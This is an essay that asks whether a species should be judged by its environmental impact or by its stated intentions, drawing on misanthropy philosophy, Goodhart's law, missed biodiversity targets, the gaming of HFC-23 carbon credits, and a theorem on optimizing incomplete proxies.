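# Judging an Intelligent Species by Its Environmental Impact Rather Than Its Intentions

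## The argument and the two questions it answers

Some writers on environmental ethics, and some scientists who speculate about extraterrestrial life, judge an intelligent species, nearly always humankind, much more by what it does to its habitat than by what its members say or intend. Their reasoning overlaps with philosophical misanthropy, a negative moral verdict on humankind as a whole that need not involve hatred of people. It also overlaps with attempts to predict what humans would do if they gained more power or reached other planets. Condemning humankind is different from predicting its behavior, but it is easy to shift from one to the other without noticing.

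The fullest example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Toby Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, under the heading "Evaluating a Species". A probe from Earth orbits a distant planet and watches it for years. The planet is rich in life, but its dominant species is causing a mass extinction and running a very high risk of an ecological collapse that would undermine complex life there, including its own. Svoboda pauses the story here and asks for an honest value judgement. He expects people to call the situation bad or tragic and the species malignant, much as they would an invasive species that threatens native ones. The observers can already make some kind of judgement from the damage and danger alone, before the story has said anything about the species' minds.

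Svoboda then adds that the species is highly intelligent. It learns from its past and plans for the distant future, so it knows what it is doing to the planet. It understands the causes and has worked out effective ways to cut the risk, but it mostly declines to use them, "aside from small gestures here and there". At first he treats this refusal as a puzzle. Perhaps the species is deeply irrational, or the remedies demand unbearable sacrifices, or some oddity of its biology stops it from acting on what it knows. Any of these might soften the judgement, so the observers hold off and collect more data.

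The new data show that averting the catastrophe would cost a substantial but manageable amount, and that the technology either exists or would exist after serious investment. From communications the probe has intercepted, the observers also learn that the species has a history full of war, and that those with the means to act would rather not pay because they put their own short-term benefits first. Some members protest, but others dismiss them as kooks or smear them as liars, and the majority do not care very much. Svoboda thinks anyone would now judge the species very harshly, and on moral grounds. He considers whether irrationality alone could still explain everything, but decides it could not, because individuals make the decisions, and an individual who takes the benefit and leaves the catastrophe to others is not irrational in the narrow economic sense. The remaining explanations are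 greed, selfishness and injustice.

Svoboda contrasts this with a case in which something like a rodent overruns the planet and brings down the biosphere. He would call that deeply unfortunate, possibly tragic, but even if the damage were as great as in the original story, he would not blame the rodents, because they lack the intelligence to understand the risk and the flexibility to change their behaviour. He then draws the parallel to humans, who know about climate change and mass extinction, know fairly well what to do, and mostly do not do it. He admits that this is merely an analogy, meant only to make the misanthropic view he goes on to defend look reasonable.

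Other writers have imagined other judges. Todd May, in a book on whether humans should go extinct, imagines a world congress of animals passing judgement on humankind. The philosopher Ian James Kidd's review of the book, *Better for Us if You Leave Now* in Daily Philosophy, discusses the congress alongside Svoboda's thought experiment. The physicist Sean Carroll came to the question through the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which aliens consider wiping humanity out. In Preposterous Universe's *If Aliens Decided to Destroy Humanity, Could We Blame Them?* (2008), he pointed out that humans could stop killing off other species, which would "slightly cramp our lifestyle", but choose not to.

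These judges differ in how much they can see. Svoboda's observers can, in effect, read the species' private communications. A real observer at interstellar distance might have little more than the light from the planet. Even that light would reveal something, according to *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011), because greenhouse gas emissions change the composition of the Earth's atmosphere and so change its spectral signature, the pattern of wavelengths that a distant telescope would detect. An observer with only this light would have evidence of what the species has done but not of what it intended, unless somebody on the planet sent a message.

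### Five terms

An intention is what an agent aims at, as an end or as a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a dentist who probes a sore tooth and asks where it hurts. The dentist intends the pain, but only as a means of finding the problem. A professed intention is what an agent says it aims at, sincerely or not. A landlord who announces that a rent rise will pay for repairs has professed an intention, whether or not he means to spend the money that way.

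A side effect is a result that the agent does not aim at, whether or not the agent sees it coming. Someone who starts the car at five in the morning to get to work may know that the noise will wake the neighbours, and still not aim at waking them. In everyday English, the word "intentionally" can cover side effects too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally in the ordinary sense, although he never aimed at harming anyone. The poisoning is a side effect by the definition used here, but calling it one does not excuse him.

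Impact is the change a species makes to its environment, compared with a stated baseline. People who assess building and other projects professionally use the same idea. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. For example, if a garden pond dries up every August and a gardener drains it in July, the frogs lose one month of water. The same act would look much worse measured against a pond that never dries, so the baseline has to be stated.

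A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. A person who weighs themselves each morning because they want to be healthier is using weight as a proxy for health. An observer who cannot inspect a species' character and counts extinctions instead is also using a proxy. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

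The powerful on the probe's planet pursue short-term gain and can foresee extinctions as a side effect, though nobody need aim at them. Svoboda says little about what the species professes, but we can easily imagine speeches accompanying the small gestures.

### The argument in four premises

No one author sets out the whole argument. It has to be reconstructed from several who each use a part of it, and in its barest form it runs like this:

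1. Intentions, whether professed or real, are a poor measure of a species' conduct.
2. The damage that a species does to its habitat is a better measure.
3. An observer can attribute that damage to the species, and not merely to some of its members.
4. Past damage predicts how the species will behave elsewhere and with more power.

Therefore an observer should judge the species by its impact and not by its intentions.

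A defender of the argument can grant that intentions count for something and still hold that an observer learns less from them than from the state of the habitat. One reason is that intentions are hard to read, even behind good behaviour. Humans take great care not to contaminate Mars with life from Earth, and a generous observer could attribute this to respect for living things. Carroll, in the same Preposterous Universe post, attributes it to curiosity, since life on another planet would be unique and interesting, and says that humans take no comparable care with species at home.

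Professed intentions pose a further difficulty because the speaker chooses what to profess. Baum and colleagues suggest that any message to extraterrestrials should leave out evidence of environmental damage, in case the recipients disapprove. But the recipients may already know about the damage from leaked broadcasts or the changing atmosphere, so the message should not deny it either, because they could catch the lie. This advice assumes that observers will trust the spectrum of a planet's atmosphere over a statement that contradicts it.

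The attribution premise connects "this happened on the planet" to "this species did it". Svoboda makes that connection whenever he writes that the species chooses or declines to act, even though his story includes dissenters and a powerful few.

The premise about prediction extends the argument beyond a species' home planet. Baum and colleagues describe how extraterrestrials who value all civilisations, and so bear humans no special ill will, might apply it. They see humanity expanding rapidly and destructively on Earth, and reason that fast-expanding civilisations may tend to destroy others, as humanity has destroyed other species. If they doubt that humans can change course, they may attack early, because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it grows. Baum and colleagues find the likelihood of this hard to estimate and offer it as one scenario among many.

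A less dramatic use of the same premise appears in the debate over anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. The philosopher David Benatar's misanthropic argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, begins from a presumptive duty (one that holds unless there are good reasons to do otherwise) not to create new members of any species that causes "and will likely continue to cause" vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. The duty depends on the quoted words, because if a species had caused terrible harm and then stopped for good, its history would be a poor reason not to create more of its members.

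### Verdict and forecast

"Judge", in the argument's conclusion, can mean either a moral verdict or a forecast. A moral verdict is a judgement that the species is good or bad, or deserves blame. A forecast is a judgement about how the species will behave, and it need not involve blame. Carroll compares how advanced aliens might regard humans to how a homeowner regards mildew. The homeowner expects the mildew to spread and bleaches it without blaming it.

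Svoboda separates the two himself. In *A Philosophical Case for Ecological Pessimism*, published three years after the misanthropy book, he defended the belief that ecological catastrophe is likely, and pointed out that a person could accept this while thinking (falsely, in his view) that humans are morally wonderful. To show that a species can be dangerous but blameless, he supposes that human bodies naturally secreted a radioactive isotope that poisoned other species. An observer could forecast devastation with great confidence, yet it would arguably be a misfortune and nobody's fault, and humans would be in roughly the same position as an invasive plant. Benatar similarly says that if people bred an animal as destructive as humans are, the breeders would be widely condemned. He does not suggest that anyone would condemn the animal.

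A species can also be blameworthy without being dangerous. The species on the probe's planet might burn all its fuel, knowing the damage this would do, and end up in a few scattered villages with hand tools. It would still deserve condemnation for what it did, but a sensible observer would expect little further harm from it.

A single fact can even push the two judgements in opposite directions. Go back to the moment when the probe reveals that the remedies are affordable. For the moral verdict this is very bad news, since it takes away the best excuse the species had. For the forecast it is, if anything, mildly encouraging: a species that can afford to stop might one day stop, whereas the isotope-secreting humans never could. (The refusal itself is bad news on both counts.)

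People also make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast as an excuse. Svoboda mentions the familiar reply to anyone who points out a wrong, "What else did you expect?" Dictators can be expected to suppress their populations brutally, but that doesn't make the suppression any less reprehensible.

The philosopher David Cooper, whom Svoboda quotes, holds that pessimism concerns whatever destroys the possibility of happiness, while misanthropy concerns failings for which humankind is answerable. Kathryn Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, also separates the two, because she concludes that pessimism without misanthropy may be the more ethically appropriate stance for some people who have misanthropic thoughts but do not want to be misanthropes.

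Svoboda holds both views. In the human case, he thinks they are connected in fact, though not logically, because the same behaviour, such as inaction on climate change, is both morally bad and ecologically dangerous. But he does not derive the forecast from the verdict. His verdict describes humanity's record, and he does not claim that moral badness causes the behaviour. Inferring a bad future from a bad record therefore requires a further reason to think the record will continue, and in the argument above only the premise about prediction supplies one. Blame requires that the species understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise. None of the four premises includes this condition, so Svoboda's rodents could satisfy all four and still deserve no blame.

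## Stated intentions and measured impact as indicators

According to the first two premises of the argument, what has happened to a species' habitat is better evidence about the species than what it says it means to do. This ranking rests on the familiar suspicion that stating an intention is easier than acting on it. Economists and social scientists have a more precise version of that suspicion, Goodhart's law, for cases in which people know they are being measured. They had banks, schools and governments in mind, so applying the law to a whole species is a reconstruction.

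### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real patterns that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, a doctor might notice that patients who keep a food diary lose weight. If an insurer then starts paying patients to keep diaries, people with no wish to lose weight will keep them too, and the pattern will fade.

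Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) credits Keith Hoskin with a very similar paraphrase, and adds that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have found the idea before Goodhart. Campbell thought that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Because he was interested in the people being measured, a species that knows it is being judged is closer to his case than to Goodhart's.

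Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it is meant to track. Suppose a judge wants to find well-behaved species and has only their statements as evidence.

In the *regressional* variant, the judge ranks a thousand species by how noble their statements are and picks the top one. Each statement reflects the species' true conduct plus some noise, such as a flattering translation or a gifted speechwriter, and the winner probably ranks first because of both good conduct and favorable noise. Its conduct is likely to be good, but not as good as its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as seemingly the easiest to overcome. A judge who knows how noisy the statements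 are can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to lower the winner's score. This gives the judge a realistic estimate of the winner's conduct but doesn't help distinguish good species from lucky ones.

The *extremal* variant occurs when a score goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the pattern. For example, the judge may have learned from ordinary species that those who talk more about nature look after it better, and then meet a species that talks about almost nothing else. That species may talk about nature so much because its rivers are nearly dead. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its designers allowed for.

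A judge can also break the correlation between an indicator and what it indicates by intervening, which is the *causal* variant. Suppose that species with many conservation conferences have healthy forests, and the judge orders every species to hold conferences. If the conferences were only a by-product of caring about forests, the order will produce more conferences but no healthier forests. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who raises students' test scores by altering the scores.

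In the *adversarial* variant, the species has its own aims and works out what the judge is counting. It may tailor its statements or, if the judge offers a reward, produce whatever earns it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

Svoboda's orbital probe watches without intervening, so the causal variant can't affect it. A problem like the adversarial variant remains, even though the species presumably doesn't know about the probe, because its members shape their statements for each other. A minister promises to save a forest to win votes, and a company makes the same promise to win customers. This distorts the statements the probe intercepts just as much as if they had been shaped for the probe.

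### A worked example

A small calculation shows how far display can weaken statements as evidence. Give every species a score for its true conduct, *C*, and let the scores have a variance of 1 across species (variance is a standard measure of spread). A species' statements, *S*, equal its true conduct plus noise, *N*, which also has a variance of 1 and has nothing to do with conduct:

*S* = *C* + *N*

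The statements then have a variance of 2, and their correlation with true conduct is 1/√2, or about 0.71, where 1 would make them a perfect guide and 0 would make them useless.

Now suppose the species discover that the judge goes by statements, and they put effort into display, *D*. Some try much harder than others, so *D* has a variance of 3. Assume for now that this effort is unrelated to conduct, which stays the same. The variance of the statements rises to 5, and their correlation with conduct falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45. Conduct now accounts for a fifth of the variation in statements, down from half. When a species' statements are two points above average, the judge should expect its conduct to be 0.4 points above average, rather than the full point expected before the display began.

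The result depends heavily on which species try harder. If badly behaved species do, because they have more to hide, the statements can lose all their value. If well-behaved species do, perhaps because they are proud of their record, the judge can end up slightly better informed.

| Effort at display | Correlation of statements with true conduct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Variance 3, unrelated to conduct | 0.45 |
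| Variance 3, greater among badly behaved species (covariance with conduct −1) | 0 |
| Variance 3, greater among well-behaved species (covariance with conduct +1) | 0.76 |

So besides observing that species make a show of good intentions, a defender of the first premise needs some reason to think that good species don't make a bigger show of them than bad species do.

These figures describe all the species together, and a judge who looks only at the most impressive statements may do worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same basic set-up, in which a measure equals a goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that a few discrepancies are enormous, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores.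 So if a few species put enormous effort into display, the most eloquent will tend to behave worse than those just below them.

### Insincere and sincere intentions

In this example, display represents insincerity. Sincere intentions can also fail, through weakness, distraction or bad luck, and those failures count as noise. A distant judge may not be able to tell insincerity from these failures, but the difference matters for the moral verdict.

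Svoboda discusses a kind of insincerity he calls moral bad faith, which is using moral talk or practice as a pretence for some other end. His examples include fossil fuel companies that advertise their charitable work. He doubts that such performances fool the public, and suspects that people go along with them because they care more about the performance than about the moral commitments. He connects this with Glaucon's claim in Plato's *Republic* that most people want to seem just without the burden of being just. Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to commit every kind of injustice. Svoboda asks his students to say anonymously what they would do with such a ring. Virtually all say they would steal or deceive, and none has ever said they would refuse it on principle, though he admits this is weak evidence.

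Glaucon's account also gives a reason to treat stated intentions as evidence. Deception is risky, so for most people the easiest way to keep a reputation for justice is to be just, or nearly so. What people say therefore stays fairly close to what they do when others can check. The gap can be wider when the harm is slow or distant, or falls on creatures that cannot complain, which is true of much environmental damage.

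Svoboda does not count every gap between words and deeds as bad faith. He exempts people who struggle with weakness of will, such as someone who believes in helping refugees but cannot bring herself to do it for fear of being ostracised, and people who think hard about a moral question and get it wrong. He finds something honourable in both. A judge who saw only the state of the habitat could not make these exemptions, and so might condemn a weak-willed species as harshly as a cynical one. The distinction matters less for forecasting, unless sincere intentions tend to change behaviour eventually.

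Psychologists have tested whether intentions change behaviour, at least for individual people. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, gathered 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared the two groups' behaviour. Random assignment matters because an ordinary correlation can't show that the intention caused the behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Roughly speaking, the typical treated person had stronger intentions than about 75 per cent of the control group but outdid only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The same researchers later reviewed this problem in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*.

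More recent figures are similar. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies. People who fill in a psychologist's questionnaire about exercise usually have little to gain by lying, yet their intentions predict their behaviour no better than the statements in the worked example did after display had made them less reliable. The comparison is loose, since the example's variances are invented and the studies measure behaviour imperfectly, but it suggests that the example's starting correlation of 0.71 was too high, even for sincere intentions.

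But the same review also gives a reason not to dismiss intentions altogether. When the researchers controlled for past behaviour in 239 studies, intentions still predicted what people did next, with a partial correlation of 0.22, which Conner and Norman class as medium to large. Knowing a person's intentions can therefore improve a forecast based on their past behaviour. It is uncertain whether this applies to a species, because a collective intention has to pass through parliaments, budgets and elections before it affects a forest, while a person who intends to go running can simply go.

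### The Aichi targets

International promises are the closest thing humankind has to a stated intention about other species. In 2010, governments agreed to meet 20 biodiversity targets, known as the Aichi targets, by 2020. They fully achieved none by the deadline. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nature* (2020), a press release on the final assessment, lists six targets as partially achieved, but a target could qualify by meeting just one of its components. Of the 60 components, the world achieved seven and made some progress on 38. Thirteen showed no progress or moved in the wrong direction, and progress on the other two was unknown.

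Governments' own reports looked better. According to Down To Earth (2020), an Indian environmental magazine, countries reported on average that they were on track to meet 34 per cent of their national targets and to exceed another 3 per cent. But countries had set those targets themselves, and *The world has failed on biodiversity targets* reports that the convention judged about three-quarters of them to be poorly aligned with the Aichi targets in scope and ambition. Only about a tenth of the national targets were both similar to the Aichi ones and on track. The promises made in 2010 were therefore a misleading guide to the results in 2020, and the progress reports would have corrected only part of the error.

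The pattern has continued under the 23 targets that replaced the Aichi set and fall due in 2030. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) describes a United Nations review that found that national targets fall short of the global commitments and that action falls short even of the national targets. The new framework called for at least 20 billion dollars a year in international finance for biodiversity in developing countries by 2025. Reported public finance averaged about 4.4 billion a year between 2020 and 2023. Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, a report on the October conference that considered the review, concludes that countries "are better at setting targets than at meeting them". The convention's executive secretary, Astrid Schomaker, also seems to look to action, saying in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action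 for nature* (2026) that the test is what governments "change when they return home".

None of this shows whether the promises were insincere. Xinhua cites tight public finances, worries about food and energy security, and resistance from powerful interest groups. These obstacles could stop a government that meant to keep its promises, but they could also serve as excuses for one that never did.

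The missed targets also don't show that the intentions achieved nothing, because impact depends on the baseline, and the promised future is only one possible baseline. According to the press release, conservation has saved an estimated 28 to 48 bird and mammal species from extinction since 1993, including 11 to 25 since 2010, compared with a world without conservation. The global rate of deforestation is also about a third lower than in the decade to 2010. These gains are small beside the losses recorded in the same assessment, but they mean that a judge who dismissed the promises as pure noise would miss part of the evidence.

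### What to leave out of a message

Governments have to publish progress reports, but a message to extraterrestrials would be much easier to edit. Baum and colleagues advise leaving out the environmental damage without denying it. They advise against transmitting a history of the recent atmosphere because it would show carbon dioxide accumulating quickly, and they warn that evidence of widespread biodiversity loss or rapid human expansion could also be dangerous.

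This advice tells the species being judged how to present itself. A message could flatter its senders even if every sentence in it were true. But the senders cannot edit their atmosphere or the television programmes that have leaked into space, which Baum and colleagues calculate anyone less than 50 light years away could be watching. Observers could compare the message with this evidence, which limits how far it can safely depart from the facts, much as the risk of discovery limits Glaucon's would-be unjust man.

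A shrewd recipient might even learn something from what a message leaves out. Any species that can build an interstellar transmitter can presumably measure its own air, so if its message described its mathematics, music and anatomy but not its atmosphere, the recipient might wonder why.

### When impact becomes the target

Impact is also a proxy for conduct, and a noisy one. Suppose each species in the worked example is scored by the state of its habitat, with less damage earning a higher score. The score will reflect luck as well as conduct, since some species have planets that are harder to damage or less coal to burn. If luck has a variance of 1, the score correlates with true conduct at 0.71, the same as statements did before any species started displaying. In this model, impact is a better measure than statements only because nobody is managing it for the judge.

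The model also shows how much accuracy a judge would lose by ignoring statements. Suppose the luck in the habitat score is independent of the noise in the statements, and the judge combines the score with the statements, giving more weight to the more reliable one. This raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82 if nobody is managing the statements, but only to 0.75 if the species are putting on the unrelated display. A judge who ignores managed statements therefore loses a little accuracy, so "by its impact and not by its intentions" is slightly too strong a conclusion even in a case that suits the argument.

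Impact works differently as an indicator once somebody rewards it. The best-documented example concerns HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a factory could earn tradable carbon credits by destroying the gas. HFC-23 warms the climate so strongly that each tonne destroyed earned thousands of credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and the peak credit price, in 2008, at more than €24. A factory could make money on every tonne of waste gas it produced and then destroyed.

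In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of Russian plants that earned credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the plants' waste rose dramatically after crediting began in 2008, without a matching rise in useful products. At one plant in Perm, waste sulphur hexafluoride had been equal to 2 per cent of useful output before the credits. Between 2008 and 2010 it was 16.9 per cent. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million credits too many. An international committee existed to prevent abuses, but host countries could decide whether to involve it, and by Schneider's account only 3 per cent of the scheme's credits came from projects it oversaw.

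This looks much like the cobra story, except that the factories left production records. Kollmuss says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers cannot prove fraud and can only point to the timing. The timing is still suggestive, and a similar pattern appeared outside Russia. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study of the Kyoto Protocol's parallel scheme for developing countries, found that HCFC-22 plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

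However, Carbon Pulse reports a study suggesting that the sister scheme's errors may have roughly cancelled out, leaving its total about right. Some plants had increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years the scheme used to set its baselines, and so received too many credits, while others received too few. The Russian plants belonged to Joint Implementation, a scheme with wider problems. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of its credits, across all kinds of project, were unlikely to represent additional reductions, and that their use may have left global emissions about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent higher than otherwise.

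Strictly speaking, the factories did not falsify their impact. They earned credits for gas destroyed, and a tonne destroyed counts as an improvement only if the factory would otherwise have made that tonne anyway and released it. The weak point was the baseline, the assumption about what would have happened without the scheme. Impact always needs a baseline, so a judge who lets the species influence the baseline has reopened the door to display. (The credits also seem to have encouraged the production of the very gas they were meant to suppress, but how chasing a proxy causes damage is a separate matter from how it misleads a judge.)

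A measure can also stop tracking its purpose when nobody is cheating. Aichi Target 11 set goals for the proportion of the world's land and sea that governments should protect and for the quality of the protected areas. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2020 press release, governments met the area goals but missed the quality goals. Area is easy to measure on a map, but finding out whether a reserve protects anything takes years of fieldwork. Manheim argues more generally that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

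The share of key biodiversity areas under protection rose from 29 per cent in 2000 to 43 per cent, which suggests that a fair amount of the new protection went to places that matter for biodiversity. The press release does not report that governments protected worthless land to reach the target. They may have found it easier to declare a reserve than to run one. In either case, judging governments only by the area they protected would overstate what they achieved.

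### Which measures stay hard to fake

HFC-23 also provides an example of an impact measure that has proved reliable. Besides reading factory records, scientists can estimate emissions from changes in the amount of the gas in the air at remote sites around the world. From 1995 to 2014, these estimates differed from the emissions expected from countries' reports by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. In 2015, China and India, which dominated HCFC-22 production, began ambitious programmes to reduce their HFC-23 emissions. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimates that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but the air measurements showed an increase.

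The discrepancy has since shrunk but not disappeared. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a scientific report for the parties to the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, estimate emissions in 2023 at about 14.2 thousand tonnes, of which between 11.4 and 12.8 thousand tonnes were missing from the figures based on countries' reports. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* concludes that countries have not destroyed as much of the gas as they reported. Montzka and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. Other known sources are too small to close the gap, and eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of it, but regional measurements cover less than half of global emissions, so much of the gas has no known origin. This is a serious limitation when judging particular factories or governments, but not when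 judging the whole species, which requires only the total.

Factories apparently gamed one measure of HFC-23, while another has exposed a gap in the official figures. A factory can raise its tally of gas destroyed by making more gas, but humans can slow the build-up of HFC-23 in the air only by releasing less of it, which is the goal. Manheim recommends asking who can alter the figures behind a metric, and no factory controls the monitoring stations. Montzka and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2024 a satellite instrument recorded almost the same yearly rise as the stations on the ground, so anyone who wanted to falsify the trend would have to distort the readings from two unrelated systems.

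Extinction is also fairly hard to misrepresent, since a government can't bring back a lost species by announcing its recovery. But it is harder to observe, because someone has to know that the species existed and then establish that it's gone. Tonnes treated, hectares designated and money pledged are much easier to inflate, because they measure efforts to help the habitat, and whoever makes those efforts usually keeps the records.

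Even a measure that nobody can fake covers only part of the damage. If humans knew that distant observers were judging them by the gases in the Earth's atmosphere, they could clean up the air and go on emptying the seas, and the atmospheric readings would still be accurate. Manheim suggests several defences against this: using a range of measures, keeping them secret, choosing among them at random, or choosing them after the event. Secrecy is awkward on Earth because people reasonably want to know the standards by which others will reward or punish them. An observer many light years away can keep its measures secret without effort, as long as the species does not know which of its traces the observer is reading.

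## How pursuing a proxy damages a habitat

The HFC-23 credits apparently led some factories to make more of the gas that the credits' designers wanted to eliminate. Goodhart's law can therefore also explain how damage happens. A species could sincerely want a healthy habitat and still ruin it by guiding its daily work by yield, profit or output, because those figures don't measure the habitat's health. The mathematics here comes mostly from AI research, so applying it to a species is again a reconstruction.

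### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a human who can change the world only through a robot. The human cares about several features of the world, such as food, clean water and woodland, and always prefers more of each. But the features draw on shared resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. The human gives the robot a proxy that counts some but not all of these features, and the robot maximizes it. The proof assumes nothing else about the robot, so a fishing fleet or a ministry could take its place.

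The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy counts food but not woodland, and some woodland is still standing. The robot could raise its score by clearing a little more woodland and growing food there, so the world hasn't reached its final state.

The second result is stronger. For any level of overall value, however low, fully pursuing the proxy will take the human below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the proxy counts and whatever method the robot uses. The result requires that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or harmful on balance. (Formally, the set of achievable states that are at least as good as any given level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that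 without this condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

A small example illustrates the first result. A species has ten units of land, of which it farms *x* and leaves *y* wild. The true value is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy includes only farmland.

| Farmed land (the proxy) | Wild land | True value |
|---|---|---|
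| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Increasing farmland, the proxy, benefits the species up to five units. As farmland then doubles to ten units, true value falls by 29 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of that fall comes from farming the last unit of wild land. At seven units the species is only 2 per cent worse off than at its best, so an observer who arrived then might reasonably conclude that farmland was a good guide.

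Value never drops below 3.16 here, so the example doesn't illustrate the second result. If true value were √*x* plus the logarithm of *y*, it would fall without limit as the wild land ran out. That may better describe a species that cannot live without the land it is clearing.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that farms and wild land compete for space. If they didn't, the wild land would not have to shrink. Forbidding any change in the features the proxy omits would also prevent the damage. Suppose the species farms three units of land, leaves five wild and leaves two idle. If it can't change the wild land, it can raise the proxy only to five, by farming the idle units, and true value rises from 3.97 to 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under such a rule every gain in a properly built proxy is a real gain, but they acknowledge that it is hard to protect the omitted features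 when there are many and nobody knows them all.

The human can also keep revising the proxy to count whatever matters most at the moment. In the example, that is whichever kind of land is scarcer, so the species would count farmland when it had two units of farmland and wild land when it had eight units of farmland. For this to work, the robot must not waste anything, meaning it may sacrifice an omitted feature only to gain something the proxy counts. It must also change the world slowly enough for the human to notice and react.

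### When following a proxy does no harm

Later work gives a less pessimistic account of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form, in which the proxy's correlation with the goal disappears as the proxy increases, but the goal keeps improving.

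Their model has no land or other resources in it. As in the earlier example of conduct and noise, the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy, and they ask how much of the goal to expect at higher and higher proxy scores. When both parts follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, each extra point on the proxy brings, in the long run, this much extra goal:

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

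Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the discrepancy, and *c* is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, each point gained on the proxy raises the goal by two-thirds of a point. But if the discrepancy varies more than the goal and tends to rise when the goal falls, the formula can turn negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each point gained on the proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a point.

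Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case of the strong form, in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur when there is least of the goal. Pushing the proxy upwards then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum. But according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

A species guided by an incomplete measure won't necessarily wreck its habitat. The dangerous measures are those that rise fastest when people use up whatever the measure omits. Unfortunately, many measures of production are like this. A timber company's output, for example, includes a tree only once someone has felled it.

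### Externalities and proxy failure

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a dye works empties its vats into a river, the fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the loss does not appear in the price of the cloth or the profits of the works. The textbook remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, is to tax the dumping at the value of the harm, so that the works' profits reflect the damage. In the farmland example, if the farmers gain √*x* from farming *x* units and pay a tax of about 0.22 on each, they do best by stopping at five.

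A tax of this kind corrects the measure only for harms that somebody counts. If humans value wild land only for its use to them, a perfect tax will preserve as much of it as humans want, but the other inhabitants may need more. For a judge who cares about the habitat itself, the species' "true value" may therefore be another incomplete proxy.

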